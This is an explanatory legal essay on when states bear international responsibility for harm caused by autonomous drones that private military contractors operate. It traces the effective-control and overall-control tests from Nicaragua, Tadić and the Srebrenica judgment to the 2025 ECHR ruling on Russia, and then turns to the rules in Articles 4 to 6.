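# State responsibility for harm by autonomous systems that contractors operate

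## What it means to attribute a contractor's act to a state

State responsibility is the part of international law that governs when a state must answer for breaking its obligations, and what it then owes. A state acts only through people, so lawyers need a way to decide which acts count as the state's own. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or omission as the act of a state. This step is usually easy for soldiers and police officers. It is harder when a government hires a private company to fight, guard or hack, and harder still when the company lets a machine choose the target.

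In a hypothetical case, State A hires Company B, which is registered in State C, to run armed drones over a city. The drones choose their own targets, and one strikes a bus and kills 11 people. Nobody at the company or in the government chose the bus. State A is usually called the contracting state and State C the home state. The territorial state is the one where the city lies, which may be State A itself.

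The case is hypothetical, but contractors already sell some of what it describes. RUSI's *From Drones to Data* describes contractors that once supplied guards and trainers and now bundle drones, electronic warfare and data services into products a client can use immediately. In September 2026, United Nations experts warned that mercenaries and private military companies are increasingly using AI, drones and new surveillance tools, according to ABC Color's *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA* (2026).

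### The two elements of a wrongful act

For the bus case, lawyers would start with the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the UN body of jurists that writes down and develops international law. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. Their authority comes from their use in legal cases. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN survey that found 163 cases referring to the articles between 2001 and January 2016, and a 2025 follow-up that added 88 decisions. It concludes that Articles 4 to 11, which deal with attribution, reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty.

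Under Article 2, an internationally wrongful act consists of conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Each element must be proved separately. If Company B's drone had hit an enemy ammunition truck during a war, the strike might well be State A's act and still be lawful. Conversely, the attack on the bus may be plainly unlawful without being State A's act.

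Anyone bringing a claim against State A has to identify the obligation it breached as well as the link between State A and the contractor's act. In an armed conflict, the obvious candidates are the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions before an attack. Outside armed conflict, it would be the right to life under human rights law, which permits lethal force in far fewer circumstances. State A cannot defend itself by showing that its own statutes permitted the drones, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether the act was wrongful.

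Conduct includes failing to act. The International Law Commission cites the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. If Company B's drones had misidentified a vehicle the week before and the people in charge had not grounded them, that failure could matter as much as the launch.

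Neither element generally requires that anyone intended harm. Unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, the International Law Commission writes, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Genocide is the standard exception, since the treaty defines it by the intent to destroy a group. Damage is also not required unless the obligation includes it, so a state that promises by treaty to pass a law and fails to do so has breached the treaty even if no one was harmed. In the bus case, what the claimant must prove therefore depends largely on which duty the claimant invokes. The duty to take feasible precautions concerns the care taken before the attack, so a claimant can prove its breach without showing that anyone wanted the passengers dead. A charge that State A deliberately attacked civilians would need evidence of what somebody knew or intended.

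"Attribution" also has non-legal meanings, which cause confusion especially in cyber cases. Chen and colleagues distinguish legal attribution from technical attribution, the forensic work of finding where an operation came from, and from political attribution, a government's public accusation. An engineer might trace the drone's control signal to a server that Company B rents, and a foreign minister might blame State A on television. The engineer's finding is evidence, but neither it nor the minister's accusation makes the strike State A's act in law.

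### Who else can answer for the deaths

State A's responsibility is one of four kinds of accountability, all of which could arise from the same 11 deaths. If the strike is a wrongful act of State A, the state must stop the conduct, repair the harm and offer appropriate assurances that it will not happen again. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, considers the duties to stop and to guarantee non-repetition especially useful for AI because they go beyond compensation and affect how a state continues to use the system.

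Company B may owe civil damages, which national courts normally decide under national law. The Articles on State Responsibility do not cover a company's own liability.

An individual may be guilty of a crime, but a prosecutor in a war crimes trial usually has to prove what the accused intended or knew. A drone operator who never saw the bus would therefore be hard to convict.

A commander may be guilty for failing to control others. Lawyers often treat this as a form of individual guilt, and Freeman and Ghahremani's *Symposium on PMSCs* lists only three avenues against private military and security companies: criminal cases against personnel, corporate responsibility and state responsibility. It should be treated separately because the prosecutor has to prove something different. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable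 if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A manager at Company B would probably count as a civilian superior, and the prosecutor would have to show that the manager knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Both standards require that a subordinate committed a crime, which is hard to apply when the machine chose the target.

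A state and an individual official can both be responsible for the same act. The International Law Commission explains that punishing the official does not release the state from responsibility, and that the state's responsibility does not excuse the official. It cites a 2001 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about former East German officials whom German courts had convicted over killings at the border. The judges observed that East Germany would have been responsible under international law if it still existed, treated the men's own guilt as a separate question, and found no fault with the convictions. Several states can also be responsible for the same conduct. Freeman and Ghahremani argue that this could happen in Mali with Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry that took over from the Wagner Group. Russia might be responsible because the force is part of its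 state apparatus, and Mali because it is the force's client.

An accountability gap exists when unlawful harm occurs and no person, company or state can be made to answer for it, in law or in practice. The failure of one claim therefore doesn't by itself create a gap, since Company B may be held liable even if State A is not. The worry with contractors and autonomous systems is that all four claims can fail over the same event, each for a different reason.

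### Why private conduct starts outside the state

International law does not attribute the conduct of people and companies to a state merely because they are tied to it by nationality, residence or registration. State C is therefore not responsible for the bus just because Company B is registered there. Attributing all such conduct to the state would be much simpler, but the International Law Commission rejects that approach in order to confine responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account and not at the prompting of a public authority.

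The rule is older than the articles. In 1923 gunmen on Greek soil killed Enrico Tellini, the Italian general who chaired an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania, along with several of his colleagues. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for a political crime of this kind against foreigners only if it has neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. Greece could therefore be responsible for its own failures, but the shooting was not its act. The duty to take reasonable steps against private harm is now called due diligence, and it applies whether or not the private act is attributable to the state.

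There are seven routes by which conduct can nonetheless become a state's act, in the numbering of the International Law Commission (2001):

- Article 4: the person or body is a state organ, meaning part of the state, such as an army or a police force, whatever label national law gives it.
- Article 5: the state's law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority, such as detention or policing, and the company was doing so at the time.
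- Article 6: one state lends an organ to another, and the organ exercises the borrowing state's authority.
- Article 8: the person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 9: private people take over governmental tasks because the authorities are absent and the situation calls for it.
- Article 10: an insurgent movement becomes the new government or founds a new state.
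- Article 11: the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own.

Under Article 7, conduct within Articles 4 to 6 remains attributable to the state even when the organ or company exceeds its powers or disobeys orders. Article 7 does not add a separate route to attribution. If no route applies, a state is not responsible for private conduct as its own unless it has given a special undertaking or guarantee.

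Freeman and Ghahremani identify Articles 5, 8 and 11 as the routes to attribution most likely to matter for companies that are not state organs. The argument over Company B would probably centre on Articles 5 and 8, and courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. Attribution can also be hard to prove. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held in 1987 that it depends on identifying "with reasonable certainty" who acted and how they were associated with the state. Governments tend to keep their dealings with military contractors opaque, and a family that lost someone on the bus might never see State A's contract.

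### From the machine to the company, from the company to the state

When an ordinary contractor causes harm, such as a guard who shoots someone, a court examines one link, the guard's relationship to the government. In the bus case, the court must first connect the machine's action to something that people at Company B did or failed to do, and then connect the company to State A by one of the routes above.

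The drafters included the first step because a state cannot act by itself. The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that an act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. Boutin concludes that a state cannot be responsible for harm that does not originate in human conduct. Other writers see no difficulty, because they treat whatever soldiers do on duty as the state's act, whether or not AI is involved. Boutin replies that this assumes the operator did something that caused the breach, which is the point in dispute. If an operator formally supervises a system but has no real capacity to affect what it does, there may be no conduct by the operator to attribute to the state.

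Boutin holds that one can always trace the harm to human choices, though people may have made them before the strike. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, an analysis of drone swarms in Ukraine, makes a similar point about design. Engineers and commanders settle in advance how the readings of many drones combine into a single action, and that choice determines where anyone can later locate responsibility. At Company B, the relevant person could be the engineer who defined what a target looks like, the manager who approved flights over crowded streets, or the technician who launched the drone and didn't recall it.

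What the claimant must prove to attribute the harm to State A depends on which decision the claimant identifies as decisive. If it was the engineer's target definition, the claimant has to connect that definition to State A, which may never have seen it. If an official in State A's defence ministry set the definition, a state organ acted directly, and the claimant doesn't need to prove that the state controlled the company for that decision.

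### How much the machine decides

The difficulty of the first step depends on what the machine does by itself. IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Islamabad, uses the common labels for human control: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. These correspond roughly to remotely piloted, supervised and autonomous systems.

In a remotely piloted system, a person steers and decides when to strike. Foreign contractors have flown explosive drones of this kind in Haiti since March 2025. According to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), the pilot wears a closed headset and sees as if aboard the drone until it explodes.

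A supervised system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, for example, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes.

An autonomous system, once activated, selects and acts on targets without further human intervention. The drones in the invented case are autonomous in this sense. The international lawyer Aurel Sari discusses a reported case from Ukraine in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*. According to a June 2026 article in New Scientist, the Ukrainian armed forces, rather than a contractor, ran a one-off test in mid-2024 in which fully autonomous drones targeted Russian soldiers.

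The categories of human control are less distinct than their labels suggest. Boutin points to automation bias, people's tendency to follow a system's recommendation when they cannot really evaluate it. A person who approves every strike in a second or two is formally in the loop but may contribute very little to the decision.

Most of the armed drones that companies now run appear to be remotely piloted. I infer this from the campaigns that reporters and investigators have described, mainly the one in Haiti, where Human Rights Watch found that operators control the strikes remotely over live video, according to Caribbeanet Roundup. When a pilot steers a drone into a bus, the first step is simple because a person carried out the act. The dispute is then about the tie between the pilot's employer and the government, a problem that reached the International Court of Justice long before anyone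 flew such drones.

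## How courts arrived at two tests of control, 1986 to 2007

In a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's court for disputes between states, first set out how closely a state must control private fighters for their acts to count as its own. The United States had paid two groups to act against Nicaragua's government, and neither included American soldiers or officials. One was the contras, a rebel army of several thousand men. The other consisted of Latin American operatives whom the CIA hired for particular attacks. The Court held that the operatives' attacks were acts of the United States and that the contras' abuses were not.

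The United States refused to take part in this stage of the case, and it had kept much of its conduct secret (para. 57). The judges therefore worked from affidavits, witnesses, congressional documents and many press reports.

### The operatives whom the CIA hired

In early 1984 the operatives laid mines in or near the Nicaraguan ports of El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. Nicaragua counted 12 vessels damaged or destroyed, 14 people wounded and two killed (para. 76). The Court found that the President had authorised a government agency to lay the mines. The agency paid the people who laid them, and they followed its instructions. American agents supervised and supplied them (para. 80).

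Nicaragua listed ten other incidents, mostly raids on ports and oil installations. The Court set aside an air attack on Managua's airport because the only link to the United States was a press report that a rebel group had bought the aircraft from the CIA. It set aside an attack on an oil depot because nothing showed that American personnel or the operatives had taken part, and it had already dealt with a third incident as part of the mining (para. 85). The other seven followed a pattern in which the CIA provided a ship as a base, the US government supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition, and the operatives carried out the attacks. Nobody proved that American military personnel took a direct part, but the Court found it enough that American agents had taken part in planning, directing, supporting and executing the operations (para. 86).

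These operatives are the closest early parallel to military contractors because they had no official status and did specific jobs for pay, using their client's equipment. One report before the Court described some of the helicopter pilots as American civilians under contract to the CIA, but the judges did not discuss what the contract meant in law.

The parallel is limited, however, because the CIA had hired the operatives to damage the ports, and they did so. The Court therefore did not need to decide who is responsible when a government hires a pilot to watch a road and he kills the passengers of a bus.

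Having the rebels claim its operations did not free the United States of responsibility either. Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the main contra organisation, the FDN, swore that a CIA official had told him to announce that the FDN had mined the harbours (para. 77). He also said that the CIA told the FDN to claim several of the raids (para. 84).

### Why the contras' abuses were not American acts

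American support for the contras was much larger. According to press articles that cited congressional sources, the force grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983 (para. 94). Congress allowed up to $24 million for the programme in fiscal year 1984 (para. 95). By Chamorro's account, the CIA paid the leaders' salaries and delivered rifles, mortars, uniforms and radios (para. 100). Argentine officers on the CIA's payroll trained the fighters at first, and CIA personnel gradually replaced them (para. 101). The Court accepted that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN (para. 108).

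Nicaragua argued that the contras had no real autonomy from the United States, so every killing, kidnapping and rape they committed was attributable to it (para. 114). The Court considered this argument in two ways.

The Court first considered the whole relationship between the United States and the contras. If the contras depended on the United States heavily enough, and it controlled them closely enough, the Court could treat them for legal purposes as an American organ (para. 109). It later called this test complete dependence. The evidence suggested that the contras were that dependent in the early years, but the Court regarded dependence as only a potential for control and wanted proof that the United States had exercised that control (para. 110). Chamorro said that CIA officers gave orders, including one in 1983 to spare farms and crops and one in 1984 to do the opposite (para. 104).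 The judges accepted that American advisers had worked closely with the contras in planning some operations, but not that the United States had devised all their strategy and tactics (para. 106). The contras also kept fighting after American military aid stopped in October 1984, which weakened Nicaragua's case.

The Court then held that even a decisive part in financing and training the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation would not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. The fighters could still have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua would have to prove that the United States had effective control of the military operations in which the abuses took place (para. 115).

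Planning helped to make the United States responsible for the operatives' raids, but planning and even target selection were not enough to make it responsible for the contras' crimes. The two findings are consistent because American agents planned the port attacks that Nicaragua complained of, whereas its complaint about the contras concerned murder and torture during a campaign that the United States had supported in general. A claimant today faces the same difficulty Nicaragua had with the contras if a government helps a contractor plan its patrols but has nothing to do with the shooting that follows.

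Because the Court did not attribute the contras' conduct to the United States, it did not decide whether they had committed the alleged violations, and it examined only what the United States itself had done (para. 116). A US agency had supplied the FDN with a manual on psychological warfare that contemplated shooting civilians who tried to leave a town and advised "neutralizing" local judges and officials (para. 122). According to the press, a low-level contract employee of the CIA wrote it, and a congressional committee found that almost no one had supervised him (para. 120). The Court nevertheless treated the supply of the manual as the agency's conduct. It refused to do the same with a second manual, on sabotage, because only newspaper reports tied that one to the CIA (para. 117). Many disputes over contractors are likely to depend on the evidence in the same way.

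### The Yugoslavia tribunal's looser test

Thirteen years later, the ICTY, the UN tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, openly disagreed in *Tadić* (1999). It was hearing an appeal in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the trial judges had acquitted of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that can occur only in an international conflict. After the Yugoslav army formally left Bosnia on 19 May 1992, the war appeared to be between Bosnia's government and Bosnian Serbs. It remained international only if the Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro (paras. 84–87).

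The prosecutors wanted the appeal judges to ignore the 1986 judgment because it concerned the responsibility of states, whereas Tadić was an individual on trial. The judges refused. Humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs armed conflict, had no criteria of its own for deciding when a group acts for a state, so they had to borrow them from the law of state responsibility (paras. 98 and 105). They also thought the conditions must logically be the same whether a court is classifying a conflict or holding a state responsible (para. 104). They therefore considered the 1986 test on its merits and rejected it for two reasons.

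The judges' first reason was the purpose of attribution, which is to stop states from using private people for tasks and then disowning them. They wrote that this purpose does not require the same high degree of control in every case (para. 117). A lone individual acts for himself unless someone instructs him, but members of an organised group with a chain of command normally conform to its standards and obey its head. A state that controls the group as a whole should therefore answer for what its members do (para. 120). The judges compared this with the rule that a state is responsible for its soldiers even when they disobey orders. In a 1926 case, an international commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican troops with orders to protect Americans joined the mob that killed them.

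The second reason was that other courts had decided cases without the strict test (para. 124). The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had attributed the acts of Iran's revolutionary guards to Iran without looking for specific orders, but largely because the new government knew the guards were doing police and border work and accepted it. A German court had found that Belgrade's financing and equipping of the Bosnian Serbs, together with close ties of personnel, made the conflict international, which is different from finding Belgrade responsible for a crime. A third case, about northern Cyprus, concerned a state's control over territory. These cases show that courts do not always require specific orders, but they are weaker support for a general rule that overall control is enough to make a state responsible.

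The judges ended up with different requirements for different kinds of actor:

- For a private individual, or a group without military organisation, a court needs specific instructions from the state to commit the act, or the state's public approval afterwards (para. 137).
- For an organised military group, it is enough that the state has overall control. The state must do more than provide money, equipment or training, and must also have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. It need not choose the targets or order each operation (paras. 131 and 137).

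They also recognised a category of private people who in fact work within the structure of a state, such as prisoners to whom the Nazis had given authority in a concentration camp (paras. 141–142). They wanted more extensive evidence when the fighting took place outside the territory of the supposed controlling state (para. 138). A government that hires a company to fly drones abroad would presumably benefit from that higher standard of proof.

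The judges held that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992. The two armies had the same structure and ranks, and Yugoslavia still paid the Bosnian Serb army's officers and directed and supervised its operations (paras. 150–151).

This scheme does not clearly classify companies. A firm that fields armed teams under a commander looks much like the organised groups that the judges had in mind. A single pilot whom a ministry hires directly would be an individual, and a software firm has a hierarchy but hardly a military one. Claims involving the pilot or the software firm are no easier to prove under *Tadić* than under the 1986 judgment.

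The tribunal's reading of that judgment also made it look stricter than it may have been. The appeal judges said the International Court had required specific instructions to commit the unlawful acts themselves (para. 114), and some wording in paragraph 115 supports them. But the Court's statement of its test refers to control of the operations during which violations occurred. If prisoners were killed during a raid, a claimant would have to show that the state controlled the raid, but would not need to show that it ordered the killings. This distinction matters for contractors because few government contracts call for war crimes.

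### Article 8 and its commentary

The International Law Commission finished its articles two years after *Tadić*, having drafted them with both judgments in view. Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of private people who follow its instructions or are under its direction or control, but it contains neither "effective" nor "overall". Lawyers look for those terms in the official commentary, which the United Nations has reprinted with later decisions that cite it.

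Instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one, but it must relate to the wrongful conduct (para. 7). Some scholars give this more weight than courts have. In an article about cyber operations, the international lawyer Kubo Mačák argues that the three are autonomous standards. If he is right, a claimant with a written tasking order has no reason to argue about degrees of control.

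Instructions are the simplest case. The International Law Commission had in mind people whom a state recruits as "auxiliaries" outside its official structure, including those it sends on particular missions abroad. Their work need not be governmental in nature (para. 2). A contractor with a defined task easily fits this description, as do the CIA's operatives.

Direction and control are harder to establish. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. Conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with the operation, and that escaped the state's direction or control, does not count (para. 3). This is close to the 1986 test. Under the commentary, owning a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's, because international law generally treats companies as separate from their owners.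 The conduct can be the state's if the state uses its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result, or if the company is exercising public powers (para. 6).

The most useful passage for contractors concerns people who exceed the state's instructions. The Commission proposed asking whether the unauthorised conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it" (para. 8). Suppose State A tells Company B's pilots to destroy a fuel depot. A pilot who hits the depot despite seeing families sheltering against its wall has acted in the course of the mission. If he then flies across the city to kill a man who owes him money, he has clearly gone beyond it. It is harder to classify a pilot who chases a fleeing tanker into traffic and hits a bus. The chase could be part of destroying the fuel or a new operation of his own, and the commentary gives little help in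 deciding which.

The word "incidental" also causes difficulty. Paragraph 3 treats an incidental connection with the operation as a reason against attribution, while paragraph 8 seems to treat conduct incidental to the mission as attributable to the state. The passages can be reconciled if "incidental" means loosely connected in paragraph 3 and arising naturally from the task in paragraph 8, but a lawyer who quotes only one of them can mislead.

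Paragraph 8 also makes the distinction between instructions and control important. A state that gives lawful instructions to people who are not its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. If those people are under its effective control, however, their acts remain attributable to the state even when they ignore particular instructions. A government that delegates a lawful task without supervising it is therefore less exposed to responsibility than one that supervises closely.

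The *Tadić* judges had suggested a different answer to the same problem. They imagined a state that asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and a detective who seriously mistreats the diplomat while doing so. They wrote that the state would be responsible because it had entrusted him with the task (para. 119). Under the Commission's general rule, the state probably would not be responsible unless the mistreatment counted as incidental to the protection. This disagreement matters in practice, because guards who abuse the people they are supposed to protect or screen are a familiar problem with security companies, but it has drawn less attention than the dispute over armed groups.

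The Commission avoided taking sides in the larger dispute between the two judgments. It quoted both and said that the tribunal had been dealing with a different issue, namely which rules of humanitarian law applied to the conflict. For this explanation it cited Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who had sat on the *Tadić* bench. It added that how much control is enough must be judged case by case (para. 5).

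### Srebrenica and the return to effective control

The International Court was able to respond in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It then had to decide whether the massacres were acts of Yugoslavia, whose conduct Serbia had to answer for.

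The Court first considered whether the Bosnian Serb officers were formally organs of Yugoslavia. Belgrade had paid some of them, and Bosnia showed that Belgrade had also handled the promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić, in 1994 (para. 387). The Court held that this did not make them Yugoslav organs, because the Bosnian Serb president had appointed them to their commands and they acted on behalf of the Bosnian Serb authorities (para. 388). A person or contractor is therefore not a state organ merely because a state pays them.

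Bosnia's lawyers replied that reality must prevail over appearances (para. 390). The Court agreed in principle and drew the test of complete dependence from its 1986 judgment. The law can treat people as state organs, whatever their formal status, if they are merely the state's instrument. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was fictitious (para. 392). But this must be exceptional, and it requires proof of a particularly great degree of control (para. 393). Belgrade's ties with the Bosnian Serbs were powerful in July 1995 and had been stronger before. The claim still failed, because the two leaderships had differed over strategy, which showed that the Bosnian Serbs had a limited but real margin of independence (para. 394).

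The Court also corrected the *Tadić* judges by treating complete dependence as a separate test. The judges had read the 1986 judgment's passages on dependence and on effective control as describing one requirement (*Tadić*, para. 112). If a group is completely dependent on a state, the state is responsible for the group's conduct much as it is for that of its own army, whereas under effective control it is responsible only for the operations it controlled.

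The Court next asked whether Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the killers. Here a claimant does not have to prove complete dependence, but it must prove instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred, rather than for the group's activities in general (para. 400). Bosnia argued that genocide is made up of many acts in different places and that the Court should consider the campaign as a whole. The Court refused, because the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule (para. 401). Anyone who complains of a long series of contractor strikes would therefore have to meet the same test for each strike.

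The Court then considered the overall control test. It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, the purpose for which the tribunal had needed it (para. 404), but refused to use it for state responsibility. A state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning that of people who act on its behalf in some way. The Court reasoned that overall control would stretch the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility almost to breaking point (para. 406). It also thought the tribunal had addressed a question outside its field, since its job was to try individuals (para. 403).

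The court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff decided to kill the men of Srebrenica, and that nobody had proved that the government in Belgrade instructed or effectively controlled them (para. 413). The genocide was therefore not Yugoslavia's act. The court still found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, because the government in Belgrade had known of the serious risk, had great influence over the perpetrators and had done nothing to stop them (para. 438).

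The tribunal and the Court disagree mainly about the law. Their findings of fact conflict less than people sometimes suppose, because they concern different periods. The tribunal was concerned with 1992, when the Bosnian Serb army had barely separated from the Yugoslav one, and the Court with July 1995.

### Whether the tests answer the same question

Supporters of effective control rely mainly on the principle the Court stated in 2007. A government that trains an allied militia and helps plan its campaign may not know about a murder by one of its fighters, and may have tried to prevent it. Treating that murder as the government's own act would make the government liable regardless of its own conduct, as an insurer is. Under effective control, the government is still responsible for what it did itself. In 1986, for instance, the Court ruled against the United States for its own use of force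 and intervention in Nicaragua, even though it did not treat the contras' crimes as acts of the United States.

One argument for overall control is that governments use proxies partly to avoid leaving orders behind, so a test that requires proof of control over each operation rewards those who keep their instructions vague. Awn Al-Khasawneh, the Court's vice-president, made a similar objection in his 2007 dissent, warning that such a high threshold would let states pursue criminal policies through others without incurring responsibility. The tribunal's point about hierarchy is also persuasive, because a government that controls the leaders of a disciplined force rarely needs to instruct its members.

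The usual way to reconcile the tests is to have courts use overall control to decide which body of law applies to a war, and effective control to decide whose act a particular killing was. On this view, both judgments can stand. Later practice partly supports it. In 2012, the International Criminal Court adopted overall control to classify a conflict in its first trial judgment, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga.

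The *Tadić* judges had already rejected using separate tests to classify a conflict and to attribute an act to a state, because they thought that a group either acts for a state or does not (para. 104). The International Court replied in 2007 that logic does not require one test for both purposes, and that the involvement which makes a conflict international can differ from the involvement which makes a state responsible for a specific act (para. 405). The Court's argument is stronger, because classifying a war means judging a relationship over months or years, while attribution concerns one event, and a state can be deeply involved with a group without taking part in a particular act. But the argument does not address the worry that the threshold for responsibility is so high that states can evade it, whatever test is used for classification.

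A claimant who sues a state needs to prepare for the effective control test, because the court that states are most likely to face has applied it in two leading cases. Using different tests for different questions can produce results that look odd. For example, State A's overall control of an armed group might make a conflict international, so that a prosecutor could charge one of the group's fighters with a grave breach for a killing, but without effective control the killing would not be attributed to State A.

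### Control over territory

The European Court of Human Rights also uses the term "effective control", but usually to mean control over territory. The court can hear a complaint only if the victim was within the accused state's jurisdiction, and one way to establish this is to show that the state controlled the area where the victim was. This test determines whether the state owed the victim human rights obligations, whereas the 1986 test concerns whose conduct caused the harm.

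In a 1996 case about northern Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey's large military presence gave it "effective overall control" of the area and made it responsible for the policies of the local authorities. The *Tadić* judges cited the case in support of their test, while acknowledging that it was not about control over armed forces (para. 128). The case shows that a state occupying an area may be responsible for how others govern it, but it shows much less about how closely a state must control a militia, let alone a company, to be responsible for its actions.

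The European Court of Human Rights treated control and attribution as separate questions in July 2025, when it ruled on Russia's conduct in Ukraine, including the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights*, and covers the period from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022. The court found that Russia had effective control over the two separatist entities in eastern Ukraine, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. Its reasoning on attribution did not depend on Russia having directed each separatist operation, although a reader who knows only the 1986 judgment could take "effective control" to mean that.

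Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explains that the judges treated the separatists as de facto organs of Russia under Article 4, because their operations depended completely on Russian military, political and economic support (§§ 363–366). The separatists' acts were therefore attributable to Russia without proof that Moscow had controlled the particular operation. For MH17, it made no difference whether a Russian officer or a separatist fighter had fired the missile.

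The judges held that planned, sustained attacks can bring the victims within a state's jurisdiction even where the state does not control the territory (§ 361). This could matter for drone strikes abroad, but the victims would still have to show that the strikes were attributable to the state.

The ruling revives the test of complete dependence, which the claimants failed to meet in both 1986 and 2007, and may apply it a little more generously. According to Khachatryan, the judges emphasised dependence on Russian support. In 1986 the International Court accepted that the contras were dependent in their early years, but still required proof that Washington had used the control this gave it. Even a generous version of the test would be hard to apply to most contractors. The separatist entities depended on one patron for survival throughout eight years. A company with several clients, its own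 investors and the freedom to turn down work has the kind of independence that defeated Bosnia's claim, so its victims would normally have to prove that the state gave it instructions or controlled the operation that harmed them.

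## How the 2001 rules treat outsourced force

Three of the routes in the Articles on State Responsibility do not require a victim to prove that the government instructed the contractor or controlled the operation: membership of the armed forces (Article 4), empowerment by law (Article 5) and later adoption (Article 11). These routes matter because control is hard to prove. Maddocks (2019), in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, observed that no court or tribunal had yet found enough evidence of effective control to hold a state responsible.

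The International Law Commission finished the articles in August 2001, two months before the United States went to war in Afghanistan. It knew that governments were handing public tasks to outside bodies, but wrote in its commentary that Article 5 covers private companies only "in special cases" (para. 2). Private contractors became ordinary in the wars that followed. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (Dickinson 2018) reports that the US government employed more than 260,000 contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan at the peak, and that they at times outnumbered American troops there. In 2011, more contractors working for American companies than American soldiers died in Afghanistan, according to press reports that Maddocks cites. By one estimate, Britain spent 60 per cent of its budget for overseas operations on contractor support in 2010.

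These totals make the legal problem look larger than it is. Most of the contractors built bases, served meals, repaired vehicles or cut soldiers' hair, and hardly anyone would call that governmental authority. The difficult cases are the smaller number who guarded convoys, questioned prisoners or helped to operate weapons. In the early 1990s, as Gillard (2006) noted in *Business goes to war*, armies and security forces began to contract out tasks they had traditionally done themselves. The Commission was therefore writing rules for a practice that was already about ten years old.

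### Contractors inside the armed forces

A contractor's employees are not usually soldiers. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, lists supply contractors among the civilians who accompany the armed forces without being members of them. But a government can enlist them. Under a 1996 law, some employees of defence contractors join Britain's reserve forces as sponsored reserves and serve under military discipline when the government calls them up. If a sponsored reservist on duty unlawfully kills someone, the killing is Britain's act under Article 4, as it would be if a career soldier had done it.

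Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions leads to the same result. It makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, which the Protocol defines as organised groups under a command responsible to that party. A company's armed team that takes orders from an army colonel could arguably meet that definition even if its contract describes it as a supplier.

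A company outside the army's formal structure can still count as a state organ, whatever its status under national law, if it passes the test of complete dependence on the state. Few companies would.

Whether a fighter's abuse counts as the act of a state organ can depend on the formal structure of his force, even if the fighter and the abuse are the same, as the Russian forces in Mali show. The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, began working for Mali's military rulers in late 2021. Freeman and Ghahremani doubt that it was a Russian organ, because no Russian law made it one and it acted with considerable autonomy. Maddocks (2021), in *Russia, the Wagner Group, and the Issue of Attribution*, adds that it also earned money from mining and energy contracts with foreign governments. Freeman and Ghahremani see a strong argument that its successor, Africa Corps, is a Russian organ,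 because it sits within the defence ministry and military intelligence oversees it. By some estimates, 75 to 80 per cent of Africa Corps personnel came from Wagner.

Russia might answer that it has lent the force to Mali. Under Article 6, only the borrowing state is responsible for a borrowed organ, provided the organ is under that state's exclusive direction and control. Oversight by Russian military intelligence is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

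Article 4 also applies to the officials who hire a contractor. When State A's defence ministry signs a contract with Company B, the signing is State A's act, even if national law treats it as a commercial transaction. If the contract requires something unlawful, such as strikes on any vehicle in a district, the claimant can challenge the ministry's decision without showing that the company's conduct is attributable to the state. Signing the contract does not alone make the company's later conduct the state's.

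### What counts as empowerment by law

Article 5 applies if a company is exercising governmental authority, the state's law empowers it to do so, and it was acting in that capacity when it caused the harm. If a claimant proves all three conditions, it does not matter how closely the government supervised the company, or whether it did so at all (para. 7). A state that hands over a task and never checks on it is therefore still responsible under Article 5, whereas loose supervision may protect it under Article 8.

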